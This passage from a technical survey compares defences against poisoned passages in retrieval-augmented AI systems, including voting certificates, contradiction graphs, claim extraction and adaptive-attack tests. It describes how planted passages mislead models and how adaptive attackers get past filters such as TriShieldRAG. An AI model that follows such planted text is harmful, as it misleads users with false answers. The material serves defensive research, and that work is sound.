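and the leading answer still wins if $M > 2r$. Here $M = 5$, so the answer survives two corrupted passages. The vote goes from 5–0 to 4–1 to 3–2, and a third corrupted passage turns it into 2–3. The argument makes no assumption about what the planted passages contain, so it holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

The same bound helps a defender who sees only the final vote. If the help desk sees 4–1 and at most one passage is corrupted, restoring the original passage could at worst reduce the margin from three to one, so the original five would have given the same answer. But the defender is assuming that at most one passage is corrupted and cannot confirm this from the vote. The bound also doesn't show that the answer is true, since the four outdated pages in the previous section's example would also win 4–1.

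Xiang and colleagues use a slightly sharper version. A planted passage that enters the top $k$ pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one, so they count only the $k-r$ highest-ranked genuine passages and require a lead of more than $r$ votes among them. An attacker who can edit existing passages is more dangerous because they can choose which votes to change. Xiang and colleagues tested both attacks using Mistral-7B and ten passages on a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where a plain vote works. The system answered 81% of questions correctly without an attack, and they could certify a correct answer on 71% against one injected passage and 59% against one edited passage.

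### Combining free-text answers

Most questions have no fixed list of options. "Two years" and "The warranty lasts two years" mean the same thing, but a plain vote would count them as different answers. RobustRAG therefore has two methods for free text. Keyword aggregation works on finished answers:

1. The model answers from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know".
2. The system discards the "I don't know" replies, which leaves $n$ answers.
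3. It extracts keywords and short phrases from each answer. It counts each one at most once per answer, so a planted passage gains nothing by repeating itself.
4. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least $\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$ answers. For short answers, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 3.
5. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage.

With ten answers the threshold is two, so a false figure that appears in only one answer disappears.

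Decoding aggregation combines the model's predictions while it writes:

1. The system drops each passage for which the model is at least 99% likely to reply "I don't know".
2. For each remaining passage, the model computes the probability of every possible next token, given that passage and the answer so far.
3. The system adds up these probabilities across the passages.
4. If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold $\eta$, the system writes that token. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose with no passages at all.
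5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answer is complete.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so $r$ planted passages can add at most $r$ to any token's total. If the clean passages give one token a lead of more than $\eta + r$, no planted text can displace it. Xiang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0 for short answers. For biographies they set it to 1 or 4, because the model can often continue a long text from the words already written, without a passage.

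Certifying a test question means working out every answer the system could give, whatever the planted passages contain. In the keyword method, words that appear in enough clean answers are always kept, and words that appear in too few never are. The attacker can affect only whether the words in between are kept, so the procedure tries every combination of them. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which every possible answer is correct.

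This certificate assumes that the attacker corrupts at most $r$ passages, and it can succeed only where useful clean passages outnumber planted ones. Computing it also requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so a developer can use it to evaluate a system in advance, but not to check an answer a customer has just received.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with one planted passage among ten. The attack follows PoisonedRAG but repeats the false text ten times within the passage.

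| Dataset and method | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no defence | 61% | – | 9% | 76% |
| RealtimeQA, keyword | 64% | 34% | 64% | 11% |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 61% | 31% | 60% | 3% |
| Natural Questions, no defence | 57% | – | 33% | 38% |
| Natural Questions, keyword | 56% | 31% | 55% | 9% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 53% | 36% | 51% | 5% |

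Certified accuracy is about half of the accuracy measured under attack. The difference could mean that a stronger attack would do much more damage or that the proof is too cautious, and these tests don't show which. The loss of accuracy without an attack is small here but larger with other models. On RealtimeQA, decoding aggregation lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 69% to 62%, and keyword aggregation lowered GPT-3.5's from 65% to 56%.

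### When passages abstain

The 5–0 vote assumed that all five passages give the length of the warranty. Suppose only two do, and the other three cover registration, spare parts and delivery. Those three provide no answer, so the vote is 2–0. If a planted passage replaces one of them, the vote is 2–1 and the correct answer still wins. If it replaces one of the two useful passages, the vote is tied at 1–1. If only one passage gives the length of the warranty and the planted passage replaces it, the only vote is for the planted answer.

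Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, checked how many passages they retrieved through Google Search contained the correct answer word for word. On average, 26% did for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. Ten retrieved passages may therefore provide only two or three votes for the correct answer.

Abstentions also weaken RobustRAG's keyword threshold. With five answers or fewer, $0.2n$ is at most 1, so every keyword passes the threshold. At the help desk, the final prompt would contain both "two years" and "five years" with no record of how many passages supported each, and the model would have to pick one. No certificate can hold in that case, because the attacker can insert any word. The published certification procedure tracks only keywords from the clean answers, so it does not rule this case out. The code used for the results may handle it separately.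 If it doesn't, the certified figures for the keyword method are too high.

A defender could require a minimum number of matching answers, say three. One planted passage could then never determine the outcome, but the help desk would have to decline every question that only one or two of its documents answer.

### Choosing the largest set that agrees

RobustRAG's keyword method discards most of the text before the final answer, which costs little for a date or a name but a lot for a longer reply. ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to keep:

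1. The model answers from each passage alone, and the system discards passages that produce "I don't know".
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one statement contradicts another, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system builds a graph with a point for each passage and a line between any two passages whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of passages with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked passages.
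5. The model reads the passages in that set together and writes the answer.

In the warranty example, the four genuine passages agree with each other and the planted one contradicts them all, so the system keeps the four genuine ones. With up to 20 passages, a computer can check every possible set in milliseconds.

If two genuine and two planted passages answer the question, the sets tie and the set with the top-ranked passage wins. Shen and colleagues justify this rule with web search, where developers have spent decades learning to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. Xiang and colleagues reject rank as evidence because attackers can manipulate it. Their argument is stronger for a help desk that searches its own documents by similarity, since a planted passage can easily rank first. A company could instead rank its sources by reliability, for example placing approved warranty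 terms above an open wiki, and ReliabilityRAG accepts such scores.

Shen and colleagues prove that, with a perfect contradiction checker, the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other consists of exactly the clean passages if they are a majority. The proof assumes that all the clean passages are relevant and agree with each other, so together they form one such set. Any set that includes a planted passage must exclude every clean one, so it is smaller.

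For an imperfect checker, they prove that the chance of selecting a planted passage shrinks rapidly as $k$ grows, if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages. The proof requires that the checker falsely report a contradiction between two clean answers less than $1/(2m)$ of the time, where $m$ is the number of clean passages. For eight clean passages the limit is 6.25%, and it becomes stricter as $k$ grows, yet the theorem needs a large $k$. The checker they used gets about 9% of a standard test wrong, though that test also covers other kinds of judgement. The proof also assumes that errors are independent, but one cleverly worded passage might fool the checker in every comparison. In simulations with error rates of 5% between clean answers and 20–40% between clean and planted ones, the selected set stayed almost free of planted passages until about 3 of 10 or 7 of 20 passages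 were planted.

The theorem does not produce a certified accuracy for a dataset, so only measured results are available. This table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of them poisoned. Each cell gives the result with no attack, with the poisoned passage ranked first, and with it ranked last. The biography column shows scores out of 100 that GPT-4o assigned as judge.

| Method | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
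|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% / 45% / 55% | 67% / 59% / 64% | 81 / 75 / 73 |
| RobustRAG, keyword | 71% / 67% / 68% | 60% / 58% / 59% | 61 / 61 / 65 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% / 70% / 76% | 66% / 64% / 66% | 80 / 79 / 80 |

ReliabilityRAG is nearly as accurate as the undefended system when there is no attack, and it avoids RobustRAG's 20-point loss on biographies. It performs worst when the poisoned passage ranks first.

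For longer lists, the system draws 20 samples of two passages each, has the model answer from each sample, and builds the contradiction graph from those 20 answers. Each passage's sampling weight is 90% of that of the passage ranked just above it, so with 50 passages, the top one has about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%. If planted passages hold 10% of the weight, the probability that a sample contains none of them is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Shen and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97.9% that most of the 20 samples are clean in this sense.

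In practice, a planted passage at the top got through much more often. In tests of Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a passage containing a hidden instruction entered the final set on 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked last. Attack success fell from about 22% at the top to about 1% at the bottom. The gap is probably again due to abstention. Many of the other samples contain no answer and drop out, so the planted passage has a much larger share of the samples that remain.

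### A geometric certificate

Both systems need the answering model to respond many times. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, released in August 2026, also assess each passage separately, but with a smaller encoder model that writes no answers. The encoder reads the question alone and then with each passage. The difference between the two internal states is a vector that represents what the passage adds. After removing noise, the system limits the length of unusually long vectors and subtracts the average of all $k$, which leaves a vector $z_i$ for each passage. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

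$$c = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - z_i \rVert$$

A few extreme vectors can pull an average far from the rest, but the geometric median stays near the majority as long as fewer than half of the vectors are corrupted. The system scores each passage by how much its direction differs from those of $c$ and the passage's nearest neighbours. It discards the outliers and sends at most half of the retrieved passages to the answering model in a single call.

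The certificate guarantees that the selected half contains no planted text if planted passages are a minority, the clean ones form a tight cluster, and the planted ones lie far enough from it. It therefore requires neither matching answers nor a contradiction checker. But it covers only the selection of passages, and the model can still answer wrongly from clean ones. It also depends on how the encoder represents the attacker's text, whereas RobustRAG's certificate holds for any text. A defender cannot check the conditions without knowing which passages are planted, and Quan and colleagues report no certified accuracy.

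The theorem requires the planted passages to be very far from the clean ones. The average of the clean vectors must be longer than 1.25 times the greatest distance between any two of them. Subtracting the overall average makes the vectors sum to zero, so with one planted passage among ten, the average of the nine clean vectors is one ninth as long as the planted vector. The planted vector must therefore be more than 11 times as long as the greatest distance between clean vectors, and passages retrieved for a real question are unlikely to be that similar to one another. In one of the paper's worked examples, the theorem did not apply and a clean passage scored as a worse outlier than one of the two planted ones, though the filter still removed both planted passages.

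The measured results are better than you would expect from the theorem alone. The next table shows results for Mistral-7B with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, accuracy under attack, and attack success.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71% / 53% / 40% | 73% / 38% / 60% | 82% / 59% / 34% |
| RobustRAG | 64% / 69% / 11% | 57% / 57% / 30% | 87% / 87% / 3% |
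| RAGSentinel | 69% / 63% / 4% | 68% / 63% / 9% | 82% / 77% / 5% |

Attacks succeeded less often against RAGSentinel than against RobustRAG on two of the three datasets, but RobustRAG answered more questions correctly under attack on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. With Llama-3.1-8B, RAGSentinel lowered accuracy even without an attack, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO. Protection also weakens well before half the passages are planted. Averaged over the three datasets, attack success with Mistral-7B rose from 6% with one planted passage to 22% with three and 36% with four.

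Quan and colleagues report that the filter wrongly flags only 3–6% of genuine passages under this attack. That figure excludes the last step, which keeps at most five of the ten passages and so always drops at least four of the nine genuine ones. Closeness to the majority is also a poor guide to usefulness. For a question about which network broadcast a sitcom episode, the passage with the best score described an educational video about teenage love.

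### What isolation costs

Some questions can be answered only by combining passages. Suppose a customer asks whether a repair in year three is free on the premium model. One passage states that the extended warranty covers the premium model, and another that the extended warranty lasts four years. Neither passage answers the question alone, so a language model that reads them separately may abstain on both. A planted passage that states a complete false answer would then supply the only answer.

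The HotpotQA column above shows this weakness, since its questions need more than one article. Without an attack, RobustRAG lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 73% to 57%, and attacks succeeded about three times as often as on Natural Questions. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into simpler sub-questions. Larger groups might also help, but only if the passages a question needs land in the same group. Each planted passage would also spoil a larger share of the groups. ReliabilityRAG lets the model read several passages together at the end, but only those that produced an answer alone. Shen and colleagues did not test it on questions that need several passages.

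All these methods also take more computation. The table gives the number of calls to the answering model and the response times each team measured, relative to an undefended system.

| Method | Calls to the answering model | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keyword, ten passages | Up to 11 | 1.9–3.7 times |
| RobustRAG, decoding, ten passages | Up to 10 parallel predictions for each token | 1.2–2.9 times |
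| ReliabilityRAG, ten passages | Up to 11 | 3.6 times (0.61 seconds against 0.17) |
| ReliabilityRAG with sampling, 50 passages | Up to 21 | 5.3 times (1.32 seconds against 0.25) |
| RAGSentinel, ten passages | 1, plus 11 encoder runs | 2.0 times (0.99 seconds against 0.49) |

Response time grows less than the number of calls because each call reads a short prompt and many can run in parallel. These ratios depend on the set-up. Quan and colleagues measured RobustRAG at 6.4 times the undefended system on Natural Questions. Decoding aggregation needs the model's token probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5 because that would have required a separate request to OpenAI's service for every token.

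Each certificate covers one retrieved set for one question. If a certificate shows that five passages about warranties can withstand two planted ones, it gives no assurance about the five retrieved for a question about returns. It also gives none if an attacker plants three passages for the warranty question. The limit on corrupted passages is harder to justify if the system stores its answers, because a stored wrong answer can be retrieved later and counted in the vote.

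## Rewriting and checking evidence before the final model reads it

A filter decides which passages the final model reads but does not change their wording. Evidence sanitisation rewrites the passages, extracts facts from them or cross-checks them, so that the final model does not read them raw. At the help desk, a sanitiser might turn all five pages into short statements such as "warranty, lasts, two years" and forward only those that pass a check.

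The four systems in this section differ in how much raw text reaches the final model. InstructRAG and Astute RAG let it read every passage and only change how it reasons about them. ShieldRAG gives it a model-written summary, and Cordon-MAS gives it only short structured claims.

### Explaining which passages to use

Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *InstructRAG*, had a model explain why it used or ignored retrieved passages before answering. To make examples, they gave the model questions, retrieved passages and the correct answers, and had it pick out the useful passages and explain how they lead to the answer. These explanations, called rationales, serve either as worked examples in the prompt or as training data. Given a new question, the model reads all the retrieved passages and writes a rationale that ends in an answer.

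This helps with irrelevant passages. With Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, worked examples raised accuracy from 56.8% to 62.1%. Training on rationales gave 65.7%, compared with 56.6% for training on plain answers. But Wei, Chen and Meng did not test planted passages, and the method may help less with those. The model already had the correct answer when it wrote the examples, so they show how to explain an answer and set irrelevant text aside, but not how to choose between two relevant passages when one is false.

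The reason a model writes for its answer may also not be the real one. In an example from the paper, the model writes that the documents point to Antwerp as a woman's birthplace, but then correctly concludes that she was born in Norwich. It had probably remembered the answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) notes more generally that a correct answer does not show which source controlled it, or whether the model made up the rationale afterwards. A sensible rationale is therefore weak evidence that the model handled its sources properly.

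### Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, add what the model remembers as one more source, much as TrustRAG's conflict check does. Their system works as follows:

1. The model writes at most one passage from memory, or replies that it does not know.
2. The system numbers all the passages and labels each one as memory or external.
3. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones.
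4. It proposes an answer for each group, with a confidence score, and picks the best-supported one.

By default, the model does steps 3 and 4 in a single call with every raw passage in the prompt. A developer can add more rounds of grouping, but each prompt still includes the original passages. The planted warranty page therefore reaches the answering model word for word.

Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG on 1,042 questions with ten Google results each. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 61.7% correctly, compared with 55.5% for ordinary RAG and 54.5% with no retrieval. On 19.2% of the questions, the model's memory and the retrieved passages gave conflicting answers. Memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts, so neither source can be trusted automatically. Astute RAG picked the correct answer in about 80% of them. The source labels made little difference to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered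 59.2% correctly with them and 58.6% without.

They also tried CompAct, which compresses the retrieved text without comparing it with the model's memory. Claude's accuracy fell to 48.4%, below ordinary RAG, because compression often removed helpful text and was poor at identifying incorrect text. Rewriting can therefore lower accuracy if it doesn't also resolve conflicts.

### Searching again for each candidate answer

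Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, use the first set of passages only to decide what to search for next:

1. The system retrieves five passages and drops any that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question.
2. The model answers from each remaining passage alone. At the help desk, this gives the candidates "two years" and "five years".
3. The model turns each candidate into a new query, such as "Does the warranty last five years?" The system retrieves five passages for each query, leaving out those that produced the candidates.
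4. From the new passages, the model writes "verification evidence", a text that keeps relevant, well-supported facts and leaves out conflicting ones.
5. The model separately writes down what it knows about the question, in under 50 words.
6. The model reads the verification evidence and the text from memory, and writes the final answer.

The last step does not include the candidate answers. Adding them to the final prompt raised attack success from 5% to 13% with Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions and five planted passages per question. An answer derived from a planted passage can evidently mislead the model even after the passage has been removed.

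Wei, Hu and colleagues concede that the second search can also return planted text, and in the same test it did so on 58% of questions. The exclusion rule may partly explain this, because it covers only passages that produced a candidate. A planted passage that the first filter removed can come back, and a query that names the attacker's answer makes that more likely.

The rule also excludes genuine pages. If all four genuine warranty pages produced candidates, none of them can appear in the second search. If no other page gives the length of the warranty, the final model has only its memory to use. A similar problem occurred in a published example about the number of seasons of the television series *The O.C.* None of the newly retrieved passages gave the number, and two were about pepper spray. The verification evidence still stated that there were four seasons, repeating word for word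 what the model had written from memory. The final prompt labelled this text "external information", and the model judged it reliable partly because it matched its own knowledge. The answer was correct, but the model had counted its memory twice, and it could have confirmed a false memory in the same way.

The table shows accuracy followed by attack success for GPT-4o on Natural Questions with five retrieved passages. The planted passages come from a random mix of three attacks, including PoisonedRAG.

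| Set-up | No attack | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no retrieval | 90% / – | – | – |
| RAG, no defence | 82% / – | 56% / 39% | 20% / 80% |
| InstructRAG | 87% / – | 53% / 39% | 13% / 83% |
| Astute RAG | 88% / – | 82% / 6% | 76% / 24% |
| ShieldRAG | 94% / – | 83% / 4% | 81% / 1% |

InstructRAG gave no protection. ShieldRAG gave the most, but GPT-4o answered 90% of these questions correctly without any documents, so under attack every system did worse than a model that ignored the collection. When Wei, Hu and colleagues left out the text from memory in the Llama-3.1-8B test, attack success rose only from 5% to 14%, compared with 64% for the undefended system, so the second search does provide some protection itself. But a model still has what it learned in training even when it isn't asked to write it down, so these tests cannot show how ShieldRAG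 would handle a warranty the model had never learned about.

### Noticing a contradiction without acting on it

InstructRAG and Astute RAG both rely on a model to read false text, recognise the problem and answer accordingly. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cordon-MAS* that the last step often fails. They use the term "monitoring-control gap" for cases where a model notices that its evidence is contradictory but still gives the false answer.

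They tested this with DeepSeek-Chat on 50 questions from SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, and 50 from Natural Questions. The planted text came from Confundo, an attack designed to survive the processing that documents go through before a model reads them. One defence, CoT-Detect, prompted the model to look for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and lean towards "I don't know". Another, Danger Evaluator, used a first call to label the passages safe or dangerous. If the label was dangerous, a second call answered from the model's own knowledge. A language model then judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim.

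| Set-up | SciFact | Natural Questions | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, no defence | 54% | 14% | 34% |
| CoT-Detect | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| Danger Evaluator | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Cordon-MAS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues take the 24% as direct proof of the gap, because the model had detected contradictions in its written reasoning, but they do not report how many endorsing answers had first flagged a contradiction. CoT-Detect also reportedly replied "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions. Under the judge's instructions, such a reply counts as a rejection, so at most 18% of the answers could have endorsed the false claim. The 82% and the 24% cannot both be right unless the two measures overlap in a way the paper does not explain.

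*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) supports the idea much better, with over 50,000 evaluations across four model families. In its tests, documents from earlier searches stayed in the prompt as new ones arrived, as they would in a long conversation. The models often detected contradictions, but detecting them did not correlate with resolving them safely. The model that acknowledged contradictions most readily was the most dangerous when it had to act. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the gap between detecting and resolving widened as size grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A warning in the prompt is therefore a poor control, even if the model interprets it correctly.

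### Keeping raw text away from the model that answers

Cordon-MAS, which Yu and colleagues released in May 2026, follows a strict rule: the agent that writes the answer never reads untrusted prose. It splits the work between four agents, each a language model with its own instructions and limited access:

1. The Extractor reads the question and the raw passages. It writes each relevant fact on a claim card with a subject, a relation, an object and the number of the source passage. The planted page becomes "warranty, lasts, five years, passage 5".
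2. The Auditor reads only the cards and rejects risky ones.
3. The Gate reads the cards that passed and decides whether they are enough to answer the question, too few or in conflict.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved cards and cites them.

The Auditor's risk score for a claim $c_i$ is

$$R(c_i) = I(c_i)\,\big(1 - S(c_i)\big)$$

A claim's support, $S$, is the fraction of claims about the same subject from other passages that agree with it. Its influence, $I$, measures how much the answer changes without it. The Auditor rejects a card if $R$ is above 0.65, certifies it if $R$ is 0.45 or less, and withholds it otherwise.

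At the help desk, no other card supports "five years", so $S = 0$ and the risk equals the influence. If the false figure determines the answer, the Auditor should reject the card. If the four genuine cards outweigh it, its influence is near zero and it passes, so the Gate has to detect the conflict. Like the influence filters, the formula penalises a fact found on only one genuine page, because that card also has no support and high influence.

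The test for agreement is crude. Two claims agree if they have the same subject, an equivalent relation, and objects that share more than half of their combined distinct words. "Two years" and "24 months" share no words, so they do not support each other. "Two years from date of purchase" and "five years from date of purchase" share five of seven words, so they count as agreeing. The planted card would then get full support from the genuine ones. The published prompt instead has a language model estimate support, which might avoid this mistake, but the paper does not make clear how this prompt and the word-overlap test fit together.

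In the main test, with 50 questions from each of five datasets, Cordon-MAS cut average attack success from 27.5% to 2.1%, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG and 26.0% for TrustRAG. The same version of Cordon-MAS did much worse on 100 new SciFact questions, where attacks succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 2% in the main test and 65.3% with no defence. Adding a check in which the Auditor uses the model's background knowledge to assess whether each claim is plausible lowered this to 26.5%. Yu and colleagues think the new sample contained more planted passages that agreed with each other, and they consider the larger, 100-question test more reliable for SciFact.

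The Auditor's prompt includes a slot for "clean reference claims", which the paper never explains. If these claims came from documents known to be genuine, the Auditor had information that a real help desk could not provide.

Cordon-MAS also declines to answer many questions. With no attack, it answered 60% on average. On Natural Questions it answered half and got 78% of those right, so it answered 39% of all questions correctly, compared with 66% for ordinary RAG. By the same calculation, it answered 64% of SciFact questions correctly, compared with 46% for ordinary RAG. It answered only 40% of HotpotQA questions, because the Extractor processes each passage separately and misses conclusions that need two of them.

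### What survives extraction

Extraction removes much of what makes planted text persuasive. A claim card has no place for an appeal to authority or a hidden instruction to ignore other sources, although an instruction could still mislead the Extractor, which reads everything. But the warranty attack works without either, because a card that gives the warranty as five years looks the same as one that gives it as two.

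Plain statements are often enough to mislead a model. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tested fifteen models and search agents by changing a single assertion in otherwise coherent evidence. It counted how often models that had answered correctly without documents switched to the altered answer. They switched most often when the altered text came at the end of the evidence and least often when it was in the middle. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), a smaller test of GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1, also found signs that models follow retrieved text even when it contradicts what they already know.

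Yu and colleagues removed the Auditor from Cordon-MAS and kept the rest, so the Synthesizer still never read a raw passage. Attack success averaged 41%, higher than the 27.5% they measured for a system with no defence. On FiQA, a set of finance questions, it was 57%, compared with 18% for the undefended system. In these tests, the protection came from checking the claims, not from keeping raw text away from the final model. A likely reason why withholding the text didn't help is that a card removes the context that might have made a model doubt the claim, and the Synthesizer's instructions tell it to trust what the Gate has approved.

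This result also weakens Yu and colleagues' theoretical argument. They argue that a language model cannot inspect text without the text affecting its internal state, so a prompt can reduce the influence of planted text but only separation can remove it. But the Extractor has to read the planted text, and if it copies the false claim onto a card, the influence continues through the card. Some of the measured protection may come from the Extractor leaving claims out. Only 28% of the retrieved planted documents led to a claim card, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a better Extractor might let more false claims through.

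### When every source agrees

Cross-checking works only if something contradicts the false claim. If all five passages the help desk retrieves wrongly give the warranty as five years, because an attacker planted them or the maker never deleted the old pages, comparing them with each other will not reveal the error.

Wei, Hu and colleagues tested this case with GPT-4o and five PoisonedRAG passages in a top-5 search. Across the three datasets, attacks succeeded 81–98% of the time against InstructRAG, barely less than the 88–98% against an undefended system. They succeeded 31–52% of the time against Astute RAG, which had only one passage from memory to counter the five poisoned ones. ShieldRAG kept the rate to 0–2% by looking for other documents and consulting the model's memory.

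Cordon-MAS counts agreement between planted passages as support. When Yu and colleagues planted five documents per SciFact question, each presenting the false claim as a correction of older research, attacks succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 62% against an undefended system. The plausibility check lowered the success rate to 26%, again by using what the model had learned in training.

All of these fixes need either better documents elsewhere in the collection or a model that can already answer correctly without the retrieved evidence, and the help desk may have neither.

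### Whether the clean version keeps its source

A rewritten claim is harder to check later if nobody can tell which document it came from. The table shows what each system keeps and how long it takes to run. Wei, Hu and colleagues timed the first three systems with Llama-3.1-8B, and Yu and colleagues timed their own.

| System | What the final model reads | Link to the source | Model calls | Response time |
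|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructRAG | All passages, unchanged | The rationale may name passages | 1 | 2.0 times |
| Astute RAG | All passages, plus up to one from memory | Each group lists passage numbers and whether they are memory or external | 2 | 1.6 times |
| ShieldRAG | A summary of new passages, plus text from memory | None required; the summary merges passages | 9 on average | 4.6–4.9 times |
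| Cordon-MAS | Approved claim cards | Each card gives a passage number, and the answer cites cards | 3–4 | 2.2 times |

In the first two systems, the links are only as reliable as the model that writes them. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, InstructRAG with Llama-3-8B and worked examples had a citation precision of 71%.

Cordon-MAS has the most orderly links, but it numbers passages by their position in one retrieved set. Passage 5 for the warranty question may be a different document from passage 5 for the next customer's question. If the help desk stored the answer with only that number, nobody could later trace it to the planted page. A system that reuses its answers therefore needs permanent identifiers as part of their provenance. ShieldRAG's summary has no identifiers, and in the *O.C.* example, text from the model's memory became "external information" while the system was still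 answering one question.

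## Testing the defences against an attacker who knows them

Most published tests of these defences use attacks that existed before the defence did. A real attacker could read the paper that describes a defence and write passages that get past it. Choudhary and colleagues tested their Attention-Variance Filter against attackers of this kind, called adaptive attackers.

Tests against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it, are still uncommon. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that most used non-adaptive attacks. In the group that includes poisoning defences, about 95% of papers reported a net improvement and none reported that an adaptive attacker had undone it. Among papers on preventing a system from copying out protected text, 38% reported that an adaptive attacker had undone the improvement.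 The absence of such reports in the poisoning group is probably due more to how rarely anyone tried than to how strong the defences are.

Researchers in other areas of machine learning learned earlier that a defence can fail against an attacker who knows how it works. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers broke ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs by targeting the statistic that each method measured. A later team broke thirteen more defences.

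### A test procedure

A developer can find out more about a defence by testing it as follows:

1. Use the full collection, because a small sample has fewer genuine passages to compete with the planted ones.
2. Run every question with and without planted passages, and with and without the defence. The runs without planted passages show what the defence costs when nobody is attacking.
3. Vary the number of planted passages in the top-k, from none to all of them.
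4. Let the attacker know the defence. Before measuring anything else, confirm that the adjusted passages really do get past the part they target.
5. Repeat the runs, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time.
6. Record what each layer of the defence did on each question, as well as the final answer.

Mohanty and colleagues followed most of this procedure in July 2026 to test their own defence, TriShieldRAG. It did badly, and they published enough detail to show why.

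### TriShieldRAG's three layers

The first layer gives each incoming document a suspicion score based on its wording and keeps it out of the collection if the score is 0.5 or more.

The second layer re-ranks the retrieved passages by trust:

$$\mathrm{trust}(d) = 0.45\,\mathrm{prov}(d) + 0.35\,c(d) + 0.20\,\mathrm{rel}(d)$$

Here $\mathrm{prov}(d)$ rates the source from 0.1 (marked as bad) to 1 (approved), with 0.5 for unknown sources. The consistency score $c(d)$ is the share of the passage's words that also appear in the other retrieved passages, and $\mathrm{rel}(d)$ is the retriever's score. The layer drops passages with a trust score below 0.35.

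In the third layer, three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer the question from the remaining passages. The layer accepts an answer that at least two of them give. If all three answers differ, it discards the least trusted third of the passages, searches again and takes a second vote, which is final.

The idea was that a planted passage would have to pass three different checks, so a weakness in one would not matter much.

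### The same defence against two attackers

Mohanty and colleagues used the false passages that Zou and colleagues released with PoisonedRAG, five for each of 100 questions per dataset. They retrieved five passages per question from collections of 2.68 million passages for Natural Questions and 5.2 million for HotpotQA. The table gives attack success rates averaged over four runs for Natural Questions and three for HotpotQA.

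| Set-up | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defence | 79% | 56% |
| Natural Questions, perplexity and duplicate filters | 77% | 56% |
| Natural Questions, TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, no defence | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA, perplexity and duplicate filters | 85% | 85% |
| HotpotQA, TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

The first layer blocked the fixed attack's planted passages on 99 of the 100 Natural Questions items, which left the other two layers almost nothing to block. The adaptive attacker evaded the first layer with all 500 planted passages, on this collection and two others. This attacker was weak, with no access to the retriever and no optimisation.

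The adjustment also reduced the attack's success against the undefended system from 79% to 56%. The right comparison for the defended system's 62% is therefore 56%. Comparing it with the original 79% would make it seem that the defence still helped.

TriShieldRAG gave no measurable protection on either dataset, but it is less certain that it made things worse. The 62% barely changed between runs, but every run used the same 100 questions, and a rate near 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points. The HotpotQA results show no difference.

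The Tri-Layer Sieve may have the same weakness. Its wording layer, which gave most of the protection in the standard test, also depends on surface features of the planted text. An attacker who knows which features the layer checks can write false text that lacks them.

### Why the layers failed together

Once the planted passages got past the first layer, only the other two could stop them. To test those two layers alone, Mohanty and colleagues again used Natural Questions, building sets of five passages and choosing how many in each set were planted.

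| Planted passages among the five | Attack success | Average agreement between models | Questions where the third layer discarded a genuine passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when they were almost always wrong. A vote improves accuracy only if the voters make different mistakes. If three models were each independently wrong on 20% of questions, a majority would be wrong on only about 10%. But these three models read the same pooled passages, so the same false text misled them all. Their agreement shows that the passages are consistent with each other, as are five passages that all give the warranty as five years. RobustRAG avoids this problem by having the model answer from each passage separately.

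The second and third layers also share a weakness, because both judge the retrieved passages as a group. If planted text dominates the group, it gets higher consistency scores in the second layer and more votes in the third. Using both layers therefore gives much less protection than two independent checks would.

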